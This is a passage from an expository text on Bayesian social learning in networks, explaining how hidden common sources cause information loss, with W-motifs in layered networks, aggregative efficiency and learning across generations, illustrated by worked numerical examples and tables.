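
The fourth network is Hamdi and Krishnamurthy's example. Person 5 cannot see person 2. She can subtract person 1's signal, but what remains is the diamond with person 2 as the hidden source, so she loses a third of a signal. If she could also see person 2, she would subtract both sources' signals and recover all five, so a network does not have to be a tree to avoid loss.

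### Networks in which nobody loses anything

Hamdi and Krishnamurthy's test covers only signals that have reached a person by some route, but signals can also be lost because no route exists. Under Dasaratha and He's criterion, which covers both kinds of loss, a network loses no information if and only if everyone sees their immediate predecessor.

Every person has to meet the condition, because one person's failure to meet it can harm the next. Suppose six people act in single file, except that person 5 sees person 3 instead of person 4, and person 6 sees both 4 and 5. Person 6 sees her immediate predecessor, but persons 4 and 5 now have four signals each, three of them in common, and she can't see person 3. By the formula for many neighbours, her best weight on each is 4/7, and her signal count is 39/7, or about 5.6 out of 6.

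The criterion is also very strict, and a network that fails it may lose almost nothing. In the reporting-delay example, nobody sees her immediate predecessor, so everyone after person 1 fails the criterion. But each of them lacks only the signal of the person directly ahead, however long the line grows.

### Layers and the W-motif

Stolarczyk and colleagues study networks in which people are arranged in layers. Only the first layer measures the unknown number. People in each later layer combine the estimates they receive from the layer before, and one final person hears from everyone in the layer before hers. The question is whether she can estimate the number as well as someone who had all the original measurements.

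Their smallest example of a loss is the network with three measurers, in which one intermediary averages measurements 1 and 2 and another averages measurements 2 and 3. Measurement 2 corresponds to the critic. If each measurement has an error variance of 1, each average has a variance of 1/2, and the two averages have a covariance of 1/4 because both contain measurement 2. The final person averages the two, so her estimate has a variance of (1/2 + 1/2 + 2 × 1/4)/4, which is the 3/8 given earlier.

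The links form a W when the three measurers are drawn above the two intermediaries, so Stolarczyk and colleagues call this pattern a W-motif. It occurs whenever two people in the same layer share a first-layer source and each also has a first-layer source that the other lacks. These sources may be several layers above them. Stolarczyk and colleagues prove that every network that loses information contains a W-motif, provided that everyone passes her estimate on to somebody.

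To see why, suppose there is no W-motif. Then any two people in a layer either have no sources in common, or one of them has all the other's sources. If one has all the other's sources, a listener can ignore the less informed of the two. Once she has ignored everyone redundant, the people who remain have separate sets of sources that together cover everything. Their estimates are therefore independent, and she can combine them without loss by weighting each by its precision.

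A W does not always cause a loss. If the example also includes a third intermediary, who averages measurements 1 and 3, every pair of intermediaries forms a W, but the final person can average all three estimates and give each measurement a weight of exactly 1/3. The third intermediary has measured nothing herself and has heard only measurements that already reached the final person through the others. Her estimate still removes the loss because it makes each measurement appear equally often.

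An algebraic condition identifies which networks lose information. In a three-layer network, each intermediary can be represented by a row of ones and zeros, with a one for every measurer she hears. The network loses nothing if and only if the rows, each multiplied by some number, can add up to a row of ones. In other words, the row of ones must lie in the row space of the matrix. With two intermediaries whose rows are (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), the outer columns require both multipliers to be 1, which makes the middle column 2, so the network loses information. Adding a third intermediary with the row (1, 0, 1) removes the loss, because multipliers of 1/2 then give a row of ones. Differences in accuracy between the measurers affect the size of a loss but not whether there is one. With more layers, the same condition applies to the product of the weights that successive layers use.

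Stolarczyk and colleagues also identify the worst arrangement. One measurer reaches every intermediary, and each intermediary also hears one measurer whom nobody else hears. With *n* intermediaries, the final variance is 1/4 + 1/(4*n*), which never falls below 1/4, the variance of an average of four measurements. They prove that no other three-layer network with the same numbers of measurers and intermediaries does worse, provided that there are at least four measurers, every measurer reaches at least one intermediary, and there are fewer intermediaries than measurers. The crowd with one unseen source has this same structure, so its ceiling of four signals is the worst case for a network of this kind. The central measurer also has half the weight in the final estimate, so half of any bias she has enters it, however many other measurers there are.

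### Random links between layers

A network with random links usually contains many W-motifs but may still lose no information. Suppose each measurer reaches each intermediary with probability 1/2, independently of the others. Stolarczyk and colleagues prove that as the layers grow, the probability of no loss approaches 1 if there are at least as many intermediaries as measurers, and 0 if there are fewer.

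The final person can treat each intermediary's estimate as an equation in the unknown measurements. If there are at least as many intermediaries as measurements, she can usually solve for every measurement, because a large random matrix of ones and zeros is almost never singular, as János Komlós proved in 1968. This proof holds for any probability of a link. The proof for fewer intermediaries requires a probability of exactly 1/2, though simulations with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 show the same jump. Stolarczyk and colleagues conjecture that a network with more layers also almost never loses information if no layer is smaller than the one before, and their simulations with four layers support this.

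The jump concerns whether any loss occurs, and the loss may be tiny. With 100 measurers and 99 intermediaries, some loss is nearly certain. But a final person who weighted each intermediary's report by the number of measurers that intermediary had heard would typically get an estimate about as precise as 99 measurements would give.

A more serious limitation is that the intermediaries have no evidence of their own. Stolarczyk and colleagues remark that they can obtain similar results if everyone makes a measurement. The algebraic condition still applies, but it is much harder to satisfy. To avoid any loss, the final person must give each intermediary's log-odds a weight of 1, because only those log-odds contain that intermediary's own signal. Each measurer's signal then counts as many times as she has listeners, so there is a loss unless every measurer has exactly one. The network with three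 measurers and three intermediaries lost nothing when the intermediaries had no signals, but each measurer in it has two listeners. If the intermediaries have signals too, the best weight on each is 3/5, and the final person recovers the equivalent of 5.4 of the six signals.

This comparison between the two models is fair because, as Dasaratha and He note, their small examples give the same results whether the state is one of two possibilities or a number. Their assumption that everyone has a private signal seems closer to most situations economists have in mind, such as diners who read reviews and then eat at the restaurant themselves.

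### Structures that avoid the problem

If everyone has a signal and each person's belief reaches only one listener, the network is a tree, with at most one path between any two people. Dasaratha and He point out that people in a tree lose none of the signals that reach them. No two of a person's neighbours in a tree have a common source, so she can add up their log-odds at full weight.

The drawback is that most people end up with few signals. Suppose 15 people are arranged like a knockout tournament, where eight see nobody, four each see two of those eight, two each see two of the four, and one sees the last two. The final person has all 15 signals, but the first eight have one each, the next four have three each and the next two have seven each, so the average is under 3.3. In single file, the last person would also have all 15 signals, but the average would be 8. Trees in which people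 see several others are probably also rare. Eyster and Rabin argue that, except at the very beginning, two people whom a later person watches will almost always share a source.

Another way to avoid confounds is for everyone to see all her friends' sources. In such a network, which mathematicians call transitive, every diamond is a shield. Dasaratha and He use this to explain why friendship networks in which people's friends tend to know each other lose less information. (With coarse actions, extra links are less clearly a benefit, since, as Noguchi and colleagues observe, they also change what the observer's own action reveals to later people.)

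In a transitive network, none of the information that reaches a person is lost, but the weights she must use can be very large. In the example with three people at each stage, the weight on each person doubles and changes sign with every stage further back, so a rational person at stage 11 gives each stage-1 person a weight of −512. If she misread one of those people's log-odds by 0.01 and applied the same weights, her own log-odds would be off by about 5, enough to turn an even chance into near certainty. This result therefore depends heavily on the model's assumption that people read each other's beliefs perfectly.

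Very sparse networks largely avoid confounds, but very few signals reach each person. If links form at random and the average person has fewer than one, the network looks like a tree around almost everyone, and Dasaratha and He note that almost everyone then perfectly combines the signals that reach her. Suppose 10,000 people have 0.9 links each on average, counting links to both earlier and later people. The expected number of paths that lead to the last person is (1 + *p*)⁹⁹⁹⁹ − 1, where *p* is the probability that any given pair is linked. This is about 1.5, so on average she has fewer than 2.5 of the 10,000 signals, including her own.

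## Learning the truth in the end and learning it soon

People in a network that sparse never learn the truth, however many of them there are. Most research on learning in networks has looked for failures of this kind. Economists call it long-run learning when beliefs converge to the truth as more and more people act. Hidden common sources rarely prevent long-run learning, so they attracted little attention.

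### When people eventually learn

The standard result on long-run learning comes from *Bayesian Learning in Social Networks*, a 2008 working paper by Acemoglu, Dahleh and colleagues, published in 2011. In their model, people choose in turn between two actions, and chance determines whose earlier choices each person sees. The network has expanding observations if, for every fixed number *K*, the probability that person *n* sees nobody later than person *K* falls to zero as *n* grows. Late arrivals must therefore almost always see someone beyond the earliest people.

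This is a mild condition. It holds if everyone sees all their predecessors, only the person directly ahead, or one predecessor picked at random. It also holds if everyone sees person 1 and one random predecessor, although person 1 is then a common source for the whole population. It fails if everyone sees only the first ten people. It also fails if person *n* sees each predecessor with probability 3/(*n* − 1). She then sees three people on average, but about 5 percent of people see nobody and have only their own signals, however late they arrive.

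Acemoglu and colleagues prove that long-run learning requires expanding observations, and that with them it always happens if private signals can be arbitrarily strong, as Gaussian signals can. Their proof uses what they call an improvement principle: a person can copy one neighbour's choice and depart from it only when her own signal is strong enough to justify it. She then does strictly better than that neighbour, and these improvements accumulate until people almost never choose wrongly.

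In this argument, a person may ignore all but one of her neighbours, so the overlap in their information makes no difference. Acemoglu and colleagues remarked that learning may slow down when a disproportionate number of people see a few leaders, but their theorem concerns only what happens in the limit.

Lobel and Sadler (2015), in *Information diffusion in networks through social learning*, dropped the assumption that chance picks each person's neighbours independently, and found that expanding observations are then no longer enough. In one of their examples, a person sees either nobody or only the latest predecessor who saw nobody. The chance of seeing nobody halves each time it happens but never reaches zero, so new isolated people keep appearing and the network has expanding observations. Yet no one ever has more than two signals. Lobel and Sadler therefore require expanding subnetworks.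 As *n* grows, the number of people whose information could have reached person *n*, directly or through others, must exceed any fixed number with near certainty. When neighbours are picked independently, the two conditions are equivalent.

Even this is not enough if people are unsure who saw whom. In another example, almost everyone sees two people from the previous group, one of whom saw nobody while the other is at the end of a long chain of information. Nobody can tell which is which, and learning fails. Lobel and Sadler argue that the main cause of inefficient learning is lasting differences in what people believe about the network, not the network itself.

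Dasaratha and He assume that everyone knows the network, so this cause is absent from their model. They prove that beliefs then converge to the truth if and only if the most recent neighbour's place in line grows without limit, which is the expanding observations condition for a fixed network. Two equivalent conditions are that the longest chain of links leading to each person grows without limit, and that signal counts grow without limit. None of these conditions depends on whether neighbours share sources.

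Suppose a person's best-informed neighbour has a signal count of *r*. The person can adopt that neighbour's log-odds, add her own and ignore everyone else. Her own signal is independent of everything the neighbour knows, so this gives her a count of *r* + 1, and her best rule cannot do worse. Each link in a chain therefore adds at least one signal, and someone at the end of a chain of 100 links has at least 101. This holds even when a hidden common source destroys almost all the benefit of having more than one neighbour.

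This guarantee can be very weak. Suppose person *n* sees only the person halfway back in the line, so that person 1,000,000 sees person 500,000, who sees person 250,000, and so on. The network has expanding observations, and everyone eventually learns the truth. But each doubling of the population adds only one signal, so the millionth person has only 20 of the million signals. If σ is 3, as in the earlier examples, she leans the right way 93 percent of the time.

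Lobel, Acemoglu and two colleagues noted in *Lower Bounds on the Rate of Learning in Social Networks* that nobody had investigated how fast people learn. Dasaratha and He credit the same four economists with an early comparison of learning rates. It covers two networks in which everyone sees exactly one person, so nobody has two neighbours who could share a source. *Beyond Unbounded Beliefs* (2021) extends the theory to any finite or infinite range of states and actions, but it also leaves speed to future research.

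Zhao (2026), in *Social Learning with Selective Sampling*, shows that people can learn the truth even without expanding observations if what they see depends on what others chose. For example, if a website displays every purchase and no refusals, a blank next to someone's name means that she did not buy. But Zhao finds that arbitrarily small mistakes about how the website selects what to display can prevent learning. These results, too, concern only whether people learn eventually.

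### Counting the mistakes

Rosenberg and Vieille (2019), in *On the Efficiency of Social Learning*, studied the speed of learning and concluded that what people see of earlier choices "matters little". In their model, each person has a private signal and chooses between two actions. Learning is efficient if the expected number of wrong choices in the infinite sequence is finite.

This is a stricter standard than long-run learning, because the chance of a mistake can fall to zero too slowly for the total to be finite. For instance, suppose that private signals alone would leave people with beliefs spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that each person sees only the previous choice. In the supplement to their article, Rosenberg and Vieille show that person *n* then errs with probability close to 1/*n*. Everyone eventually learns, but the expected number of mistakes among the first *n* people grows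 like the logarithm of *n*, without limit.

Their main finding is that, for any distribution of signals, learning is efficient when people see every earlier choice if and only if it is efficient when they see just the last one. Let *F*(*q*) be the probability that someone's signal alone would lead her to assign state 1 a probability below *q*. Learning is efficient only if the integral of 1/*F*(*q*) from 0 to 1 is finite, which requires very strong signals to be fairly common. The Gaussian signals in Dasaratha and He's model don't meet this condition because very strong ones are too rare.

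Rosenberg and Vieille also found that if each person sees one randomly chosen predecessor, learning is inefficient even with signals that pass the test. A late arrival's chance of error is close to the average chance of error among everyone before her. That average always includes person 1's chance of error, so it can't fall faster than 1/*n*, and the expected number of mistakes is infinite.

Their conclusion is correct for the networks they study, but Dasaratha and He point out that these networks exclude confounds. Someone who sees all her predecessors sees every common source, and someone who sees only one predecessor has no two neighbours who could share an unseen source.

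Their criterion also gives only a yes or no answer. In Dasaratha and He's model, where people see each other's exact beliefs, the expected number of wrong choices is finite whenever people use some fixed share of all signals in the long run, however small. So two networks can both meet the criterion while one produces many times as many mistakes as the other.

### Aggregative efficiency

Dasaratha and He define a network's aggregative efficiency as the limit of *r*ᵢ/*i* as *i* grows, where *r*ᵢ is person *i*'s signal count. It is the fraction of all signals received so far that late arrivals' beliefs reflect. If it is 1/3, the 3,000th person is about as accurate as someone with 1,000 independent signals.

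In the single file, person *i* has *i* signals, so aggregative efficiency is 1. If people instead form ten separate lines, in which person *i* sees only person *i* − 10, each line pools only every tenth signal, so aggregative efficiency is 1/10. Everyone eventually learns the truth in both networks. But if σ is 3, the hundredth person favors the true state 99.96 percent of the time in the single file and only 85 percent of the time in the ten lines, where she has ten signals instead of 100.

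People in the ten lines lose nine signals in ten because no link carries those signals to them, not because of any hidden common source. Confounds can cause an equally large loss even when the signals do arrive. If people come in groups of twenty and everyone sees the whole previous group, every earlier group's signals reach each person, but Dasaratha and He's formula still gives an aggregative efficiency of just under a tenth.

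(The limit does not always exist. If even-numbered people form a single file and odd-numbered people see nobody, *r*ᵢ/*i* approaches 1/2 for the even-numbered people and 0 for the others. Dasaratha and He suggest computing it separately for each group in such cases.)

### When speed matters for welfare

Higher aggregative efficiency does not always make people better off, because it measures only long-run learning. In one example network, the first twenty people see nobody, so each has only their own signal. Person 21 sees all twenty of them, and everyone after that sees the person directly ahead. Aggregative efficiency is 1 because everyone from person 21 onwards has the information from all earlier signals.

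The next table compares this network with the single file and the ten lines. As before, people see their neighbours' exact beliefs, but now each person must also choose between two options, only one of which is right. The last three columns give the expected number of wrong choices in the infinite sequence, for signals of different strengths.

| Network | Aggregative efficiency | One signal is right 98% of the time (σ = 0.5) | 63% (σ = 3) | 51% (σ = 30) |
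| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single file | 1 | 0.025 | 4.3 | 450 |
| Ten separate lines | 0.1 | 0.25 | 43 | 4,500 |
| Late start | 1 | 0.46 | 8.4 | 450 |

The ten lines always produce ten times as many mistakes as the single file, because each line is a copy of it. When signals are precise, the late start produces more mistakes than the ten lines, despite having ten times their aggregative efficiency. Two or three precise signals are enough to make almost anyone choose correctly, so nearly all the mistakes come from people who choose alone, and the late start has twenty of them instead of ten. When signals are very weak, people need hundreds of them to choose well. The first twenty people would then do badly in any network, so the late start adds almost no mistakes.

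Dasaratha and He prove a general version of this in Proposition 8. If two networks both have positive aggregative efficiency and signals are weak enough, the network with higher aggregative efficiency gives a higher total of everyone's expected utility. The total may discount later people's utility, as long as the discount is small enough. The result holds for the squared penalty in their main model and, under mild conditions, for other decisions, including a choice between two options.

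The proof compares the two networks at the person whose place in line is about σ². If aggregative efficiency is *e*, she has about *e*σ² signals with variance σ², which makes her as accurate as someone with *e* signals of variance 1. The gap between her accuracy in the two networks therefore doesn't shrink as signals get weaker. People early in line might be better off in the network with lower aggregative efficiency, but they learn almost nothing in either network when signals are weak, so any advantage they have becomes negligible.

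If signals are weak, person *i* errs with the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below −√(*ei*)/σ. Adding this up over everyone gives an expected number of mistakes of approximately σ²/(2*e*), so halving aggregative efficiency roughly doubles the number. With σ = 30 and *e* = 1, the formula gives 450, as in the table.

The planner also has to be patient because the benefits of higher aggregative efficiency come late. A planner who cares almost entirely about the first twenty people would prefer the ten lines to the late start at any signal strength, since the second ten people have two signals each in the ten lines and only one in the late start. The argument requires a more patient planner when signals are weaker. With a variance of 900, the discount factor in Dasaratha and He's proof is about 0.9992 per person, which gives the 900th person about half the weight of the first.

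### A loss that grows without bound

Dasaratha and He's Example 3 also shows that the loss of welfare from confounds can have no upper limit. People arrive in generations of *K*, and everyone sees the whole previous generation but nobody earlier. As *K* grows, each signal becomes weaker, so that a generation's signals always contain the same total information. They measure the loss against a network in which everyone sees all their predecessors and therefore loses nothing.

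From the third generation on, each generation adds at most three signals to a person's count. People in roughly the first *K*/3 generations therefore have at most two generations' worth of information, and their chance of error stays above a fixed level. There are about *K*²/3 of these people, so the total loss grows at least in proportion to *K*². When everyone sees everyone, the total loss grows only in proportion to *K*, because a few generations' worth of information is enough to make mistakes rare. The ratio of the two losses grows without limit as generations get larger.

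Suppose that all of one generation's signals together would point the right way 84 percent of the time. With the weights calculated exactly, the generations network produces about 25 times as many wrong choices as the full network when *K* is 100, and about 240 times as many when *K* is 1,000.

These ratios compare total mistakes over an infinite future without discounting, and most of the extra mistakes come late. Over the first ten generations of 100 people, the generations network produces about 180 wrong choices and the full network about 50, a ratio of less than four.

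## How much is lost when people arrive in generations

Dasaratha and He prove for a wide class of networks that when people see only the generation before them, each generation ends up adding fewer than two signals to what people know, however large it is. They also work out what changes if people can see further back, and give a partial result for random links.

### Ten people at a time

Suppose ten people act in each generation, and each sees all ten members of the previous generation and nobody earlier. The second column of the table below counts a person's own signal and those of everyone in earlier generations, all of which could have reached her.

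| Generation | Signals available | Signal count | Gain over the previous generation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | |
| 2 | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| 3 | 21 | 12.98 | 1.98 |
| 4 | 31 | 14.95 | 1.97 |
| 5 | 41 | 16.90 | 1.96 |
| 10 | 91 | 26.61 | 1.93 |

Generation 2 sees ten independent beliefs and loses no information. But all ten of its members observed the same ten people, so their beliefs share ten signals. Generation 3 cannot see where those signals came from, and people learn very slowly from then on.

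The formula for many neighbours with one unseen source gives these numbers. Suppose everyone in a generation has a signal count of *r*. One of those signals is her own, and the other *r* − 1 came from the people she saw, who were the same for everyone in her generation. The next generation therefore sees *K* neighbours with an unseen source worth *r* − 1 signals. Putting *K*₁ = *r* − 1 and *K*₂ = *K* into the formula gives a new count of 1 + *Kr*²/(1 + *K*(*r* − 1)), which exceeds *r* by

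gain = 1 + (*K* − 1)*r* / (*Kr* − (*K* − 1)).

With ten people per generation, this is 1 + 9*r*/(10*r* − 9). It equals 10 when *r* is 1 and about 1.98 when *r* is 11.

The gain is small because averaging the neighbours' beliefs leaves the noise in the part that comes from their unseen common source. The average of ten beliefs has a mean of *r*. Its variance is *r* − 1 from the common part plus 0.1 from the ten neighbours' own signals, or *r* − 0.9 in total. A single neighbour's belief has the same mean and a variance of *r*, so averaging ten reduces the variance by only 0.9. The squared mean divided by the variance is then *r*²/(*r* − 0.9), which is close to *r* + 0.9 when *r* is large, compared with *r* for a single neighbour. Seeing ten neighbours is therefore about as good as seeing one and getting 0.9 of an extra signal. The person's own signal brings the gain to about 1.9 signals.

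With *K* people per generation, the gain tends to 2 − 1/*K*. Aggregative efficiency is this gain divided by *K*, so it is 0.19 with ten people per generation and about 0.02 with a hundred.

Most of what someone in generation 4 knows comes from the first generation, the only one whose beliefs were independent when others saw them. She gives her own signal a weight of 1 and each generation-1 signal a weight of 1.17, but each generation-2 signal gets only 0.117 and each generation-3 signal 0.107.

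No information would be lost here if only the first generation had signals, as in the layered networks of Stolarczyk and colleagues, because everyone in the second generation would already have the best possible estimate and would pass it on unchanged.

### Bounds for early generations

A limit may be uninformative about the first few generations, so Dasaratha and He also prove bounds that hold from early on. Proposition 4, which underlies the welfare loss in Example 3, limits the gain to at most three signals per generation from the third onwards. For the same network, the recursion above gives a slightly tighter bound of two signals over the same generations, because the gain is below two whenever the previous count is above *K* − 1, and the count is already *K* + 1 in generation 2.

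Generation 2 still learns well because it combines *K* independent signals, but even that advantage can easily disappear (Proposition 5). Suppose one additional person, a founder, acts before everyone else, and only the first generation sees her. With a hundred people per generation, the counts compare as follows.

| Generation | Count without a founder | Count with a founder |
| --- | --- | --- |
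| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 101 | 4.96 |
| 3 | 103.0 | 7.20 |

Seeing the founder doubles the information each member of the first generation has, but the second generation then has many neighbours who share one source it cannot see, so its signal count stays below five for any *K*. After that, each generation again adds at most three signals. Later generations gain about two signals each in both networks, so the network without a founder permanently stays more than 90 signals ahead.

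A single common source at the start of a tradition can therefore cause the loss of nearly a whole generation's worth of evidence. This is a worst case, since it requires that everyone in the first generation sees the founder and that nobody later can.

### Fewer links and less overlap

It seems natural to blame these losses on everyone watching the same people. If each person watched only a few members of the previous generation, neighbours would have fewer sources in common. Theorem 1 covers this possibility for networks that Dasaratha and He call symmetric. In these, everyone sees *d* people from the previous generation, any two people in the same generation have exactly *c* of these neighbours in common, and the pattern of links is the same in every generation. The theorem states that the gain per generation tends to

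1 + (*d*² − *d*)/(*d*² − *d* + *c*).

When *d* is 1, the fraction is zero and each generation adds one signal, as when people arrive in single file. When *d* is larger, the gain rises with the number of neighbours and falls with the overlap. The fraction is always less than 1, so each generation adds fewer than two signals.

The proof has three steps, and the argument about averages above is a special case of the last one.

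It begins with the paths that lead back from each person. Imagine starting from someone in a late generation, moving to one of her neighbours at random, then to one of that neighbour's neighbours, and so on. Everyone in a generation gives her neighbours the same weight, so the chance that this walk ends at a particular early person is proportional to the weight that the late person's belief puts on that early person's signal. Now start a second walk from someone else in the same late generation. The two people share *c* of their *d* neighbours, so the walks can be arranged to take the same first step with probability *c*/*d*, after which they stay together. The gap between the two people's chances of reaching any given position therefore shrinks by a factor of at least (*d* − *c*)/*d* with each generation back. If everyone has three neighbours and shares one with each other person, it shrinks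 by at least a third each time. (This requires some overlap, but a symmetric network without overlap is possible only if everyone has a single neighbour, since *K* people with *d* separate neighbours each would need *Kd* people to watch.)

Two people in the same late generation therefore give nearly equal weights to every old signal, though their weights on recent signals may differ. The part of their beliefs that comes from old signals keeps growing, while the part that differs stays bounded, so the correlation between their beliefs tends to 1.

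Given this correlation, the best weight on each neighbour's log-odds is *V*/(*V* + (*d* − 1)*C*), where *V* is the variance of each neighbour's log-odds and *C* is the covariance between any two neighbours' log-odds. As *C* approaches *V*, this weight tends to 1/*d*, so a late person roughly averages her neighbours' log-odds and adds her own signal. The *d* neighbours' signals together get a weight of about one, whereas counting them fully would require a weight of one on each.

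What remains is to find how much variance the averaging removes. Let *D* be *V* − *C*, the part of a person's variance that she does not share with someone else in her generation. Her own signal contributes 1 to it. The rest comes from the *d* − *c* neighbours whom the other person does not see, each with a weight of 1/*d*, so

*D* = 1 + *D*(*d* − *c*)/*d*²,

which gives *D* = *d*²/(*d*² − *d* + *c*). Averaging *d* neighbours removes a share 1 − 1/*d* of this unshared variance. Each unit of variance removed is again worth about one signal, because *V* is by now very large. Multiplying *D* by 1 − 1/*d* and adding 1 for the person's own signal gives the formula in the theorem.

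### Why sparse links do not speed up learning

According to the formula, less overlap should help, but in a symmetric network it also means fewer neighbours. By Corollary 1, if everyone has at least two neighbours and no two people see exactly the same set, the gain always tends to 2 − 1/*K*, the same as when everyone sees the whole previous generation.

This comes from a counting argument in the theory of combinatorial designs. Suppose Ann is one person in a generation. She shares *c* neighbours with each of the *K* − 1 others in her generation, which makes *c*(*K* − 1) shared neighbours, counting repeats. By a known theorem about such designs, everyone in the previous generation has exactly *d* watchers, so each of Ann's *d* neighbours has *d* − 1 watchers besides her. The total is therefore also *d*(*d* − 1). Equating the two gives *c*(*K* − 1) = *d*(*d* − 1), and the formula in Theorem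 1 then reduces to 2 − 1/*K*.

With seven people per generation, for example, there are symmetric patterns in which each person sees three people and any two observers have one of them in common, each sees four with two in common, or each sees six with five in common. The gain is 13/7, or about 1.86, in all three patterns, and also when everyone sees all seven.

The corollary leaves out the case in which everyone watches the same *d* prominent people. The gain is then 2 − 1/*d* signals per generation, whatever the generation's size. If a hundred people all watch the same ten, they gain 1.9 signals per generation, and nobody learns from the other ninety.

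The next table shows a larger example, calculated with the exact weights in each generation. Each generation has 993 people. In the sparse network, everyone sees 32 of them, and any two people in a generation have exactly one neighbour in common.

| Generation | Signals available | Count if everyone sees all 993 | Count if everyone sees 32 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 994 | 994 | 33 |
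| 3 | 1,987 | 996 | 545.5 |
| 4 | 2,980 | 998 | 1,031 |
| 5 | 3,973 | 1,000 | 1,061 |
| 6 | 4,966 | 1,002 | 1,064 |
| 7 | 5,959 | 1,004 | 1,066 |

Two people in the sparse network share only one neighbour out of 32, and learning is fast until generation 4. But by then almost everyone has a path back to almost everyone in generation 1, and people's beliefs are nearly the same. From generation 6 onwards, people in the sparse network learn no faster than those in the dense one.

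People in generations 2 and 3 do much better if they see everyone, but people in all later generations do slightly better in the sparse network, which ends up about 62 signals ahead and stays there. Neither pattern lets people learn much more than one generation's worth of signals in any reasonable time.

### A rule that would lose much less

The links in these networks don't themselves prevent learning, because signals do reach later people. The 2021 version of Dasaratha and He's paper shows that a planner who tells everyone how to weight what they see can let people eventually accumulate arbitrarily close to *K* signals per generation. The planner does this by making people put extra weight on their own signals. The result covers symmetric networks with some overlap in which every position can eventually influence every other.

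For example, suppose that in the network with ten people per generation, everyone announces her own signal, in log-odds, plus the plain average of the ten announcements she sees. Each earlier signal then has a weight of exactly 1/10 in her announcement. In generation *t*, the announcement has a mean of *t* and a variance of 1 + (*t* − 1)/10, so it is as accurate as *t*²/(1 + (*t* − 1)/10) independent signals. In generation 100, this is 917 of the 991 available signals, compared with about 198 if everyone used rational weights.

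Rational people always give their neighbours a total weight slightly above one (1.07 in generation 4), so their rule looks almost identical to the planner's. But the excess compounds, because each generation applies it to beliefs that already contain it. The second generation also adds up the first generation's beliefs instead of averaging them. By generation 100, each first-generation signal has about 40 times the weight of a generation-99 signal, whereas the planner's rule weights them equally.

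Nobody in this model would choose to follow the planner's rule, because people care only about their own accuracy and the rule helps only those who come later. Someone in generation 100 who ignored the rule while everyone else followed it would have information worth all 991 signals instead of 917. The announcements are also far too cautious to serve as beliefs, and generation 100 would have to multiply them by about nine to make them calibrated. Everyone knows this factor, so rescaling loses no information, but the rescaled announcement gives one's own signal nine times the weight it deserves.

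The rule also makes the early generations worse off. Generation 2 would have only 3.6 signals instead of 11, and the rule doesn't do better than rational weights until generation 5, so it would suit only a patient planner.

People can follow such a rule only because their actions are rich enough to reflect the extra weight they put on their own signals. *The Social Learning Barrier* proves that if people act repeatedly and their actions also have to be correct choices, even a planner cannot make the slowest learner learn faster than a fixed rate.

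### Seeing several generations back

People who can't see their neighbours' sources might learn faster if they could look further back. In Theorem 2, Dasaratha and He assume that everyone sees all members of the last *L* generations. They prove that the gain per generation then settles at a limit that rises with both *K* and *L* but never exceeds 4 − 4/*K*.

With ten people per generation, letting everyone see two generations instead of one produces an odd pattern.

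| Generation | Signals available | Count if people see one generation | Count if people see two generations | Gain with two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 21 | 12.98 | 21 | 10 |
| 4 | 31 | 14.95 | 23.00 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 41 | 16.90 | 29.98 | 6.98 |
| 6 | 51 | 18.86 | 32.04 | 2.06 |
| 7 | 61 | 20.80 | 37.46 | 5.43 |
| 8 | 71 | 22.74 | 39.59 | 2.12 |

Generation 3 sees everyone before it and loses no information. Generation 4 sees generations 2 and 3 but not generation 1, whose signals are in the beliefs of both. It can do little more than average generation 3's beliefs, giving them a total weight of 1.11 and generation 2's beliefs a total of −0.12.

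This helps generation 5. Generation 4's beliefs consist almost entirely of its members' own signals and an average of generation 3's beliefs, which generation 5 can see and subtract. Only a small influence from generation 2 remains mixed with the signals. Generation 5 therefore puts a total weight of 6.64 on generation 4 and −5.90 on generation 3, and it recovers most of generation 4's signals.

But generation 5's beliefs contain generation 3's with a weight of −5.90, and generation 6 can't see generation 3. So generation 6 learns very little, and generation 7 benefits in turn. Each time people remove a confound by subtracting older beliefs, their own beliefs then include those older beliefs with a minus sign. This creates a new confound for the next generation, which can't see the people whose beliefs were subtracted.

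The swings gradually die out, with each eventually about nine tenths as large as the one before. People then give the previous generation a total weight of 1.95 and the generation before that −0.95, and the gain settles at 2.75.

Two formulas from the proof make this precise. Let *b* be the total weight that people put on the last generation. The gain is 1 + (1 − 1/*K*)*b*, so people learn more when they can safely lean harder on the last generation. The weight itself is

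*b* = 1 + (*K* − 1)/*H*,

where *H* is *K* times the variance in the last generation's average log-odds that the older visible generations leave unexplained. If the older generations explain everything except the last generation's own signals, *H* is 1, *b* is *K* and the gain is *K*, so nothing is lost. If they explain almost nothing, *H* is very large and *b* is close to 1. In the example, *H* is 81 for generation 4 and 1.6 for generation 5.

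Seeing several generations may help only a little, but the gain can't fall below 2 − 1/*K*, the long-run gain from seeing one, because *b* is always greater than 1 when *K* is at least 2. This bound is Proposition 6, and it holds in every generation, not only in the limit.

To find the limit, Dasaratha and He look at the changes in total log-odds from each generation to the next. Conditional on the state, each change is correlated only with the changes immediately before and after it. This turns the calculation of *H* into a continued fraction, whose limiting value comes from an *L* × *L* matrix. The top-left entry is *K*, all other entries on or next to the diagonal are *K* − 1, and the rest are zero. If ρ is the largest eigenvalue of this matrix, the limiting gain is (ρ + *K* − 1)/*K*. For *K* = 10 and *L* = 2, the matrix has rows (10, 9) and (9, 9), its largest eigenvalue is 18.51, and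 the gain is (18.51 + 9)/10, or 2.75.

The largest eigenvalue of a matrix without negative entries can't exceed its largest row sum. Here that sum is at most 3(*K* − 1), so the gain can't exceed 4(*K* − 1)/*K*. The formula gives the following limits for ten people per generation.

| Generations visible | Long-run gain per generation |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.90 |
| 2 | 2.75 |
| 3 | 3.10 |
| 5 | 3.37 |
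| 10 | 3.53 |
| Any fixed number | below 3.6 |
| All | 10 |

Seeing the tenth generation back adds almost nothing to the long-run gain, but seeing all earlier generations removes the loss entirely. With a thousand people per generation, the long-run gain is fewer than four signals when people see a limited number of generations and a thousand when they see all of them. Early generations lose nothing, because the loss starts only when there is a generation that people can't see. With ten visible generations of ten people each, everyone in generation 11 still has all 101 signals. An organisation that keeps records for a fixed number of years would therefore learn quickly at first and slow down only when its oldest records disappear.

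### Random links

Real people do not divide their attention so evenly that any two of them share exactly *c* neighbours. In Theorem 3, each person instead sees *d* members of the previous generation chosen at random. The result concerns very large generations, and it lets the number of neighbours grow with them as *d* = *K*^α, for some α between 0 and 1/4. (The proof also needs 1/α not to be a whole number.)

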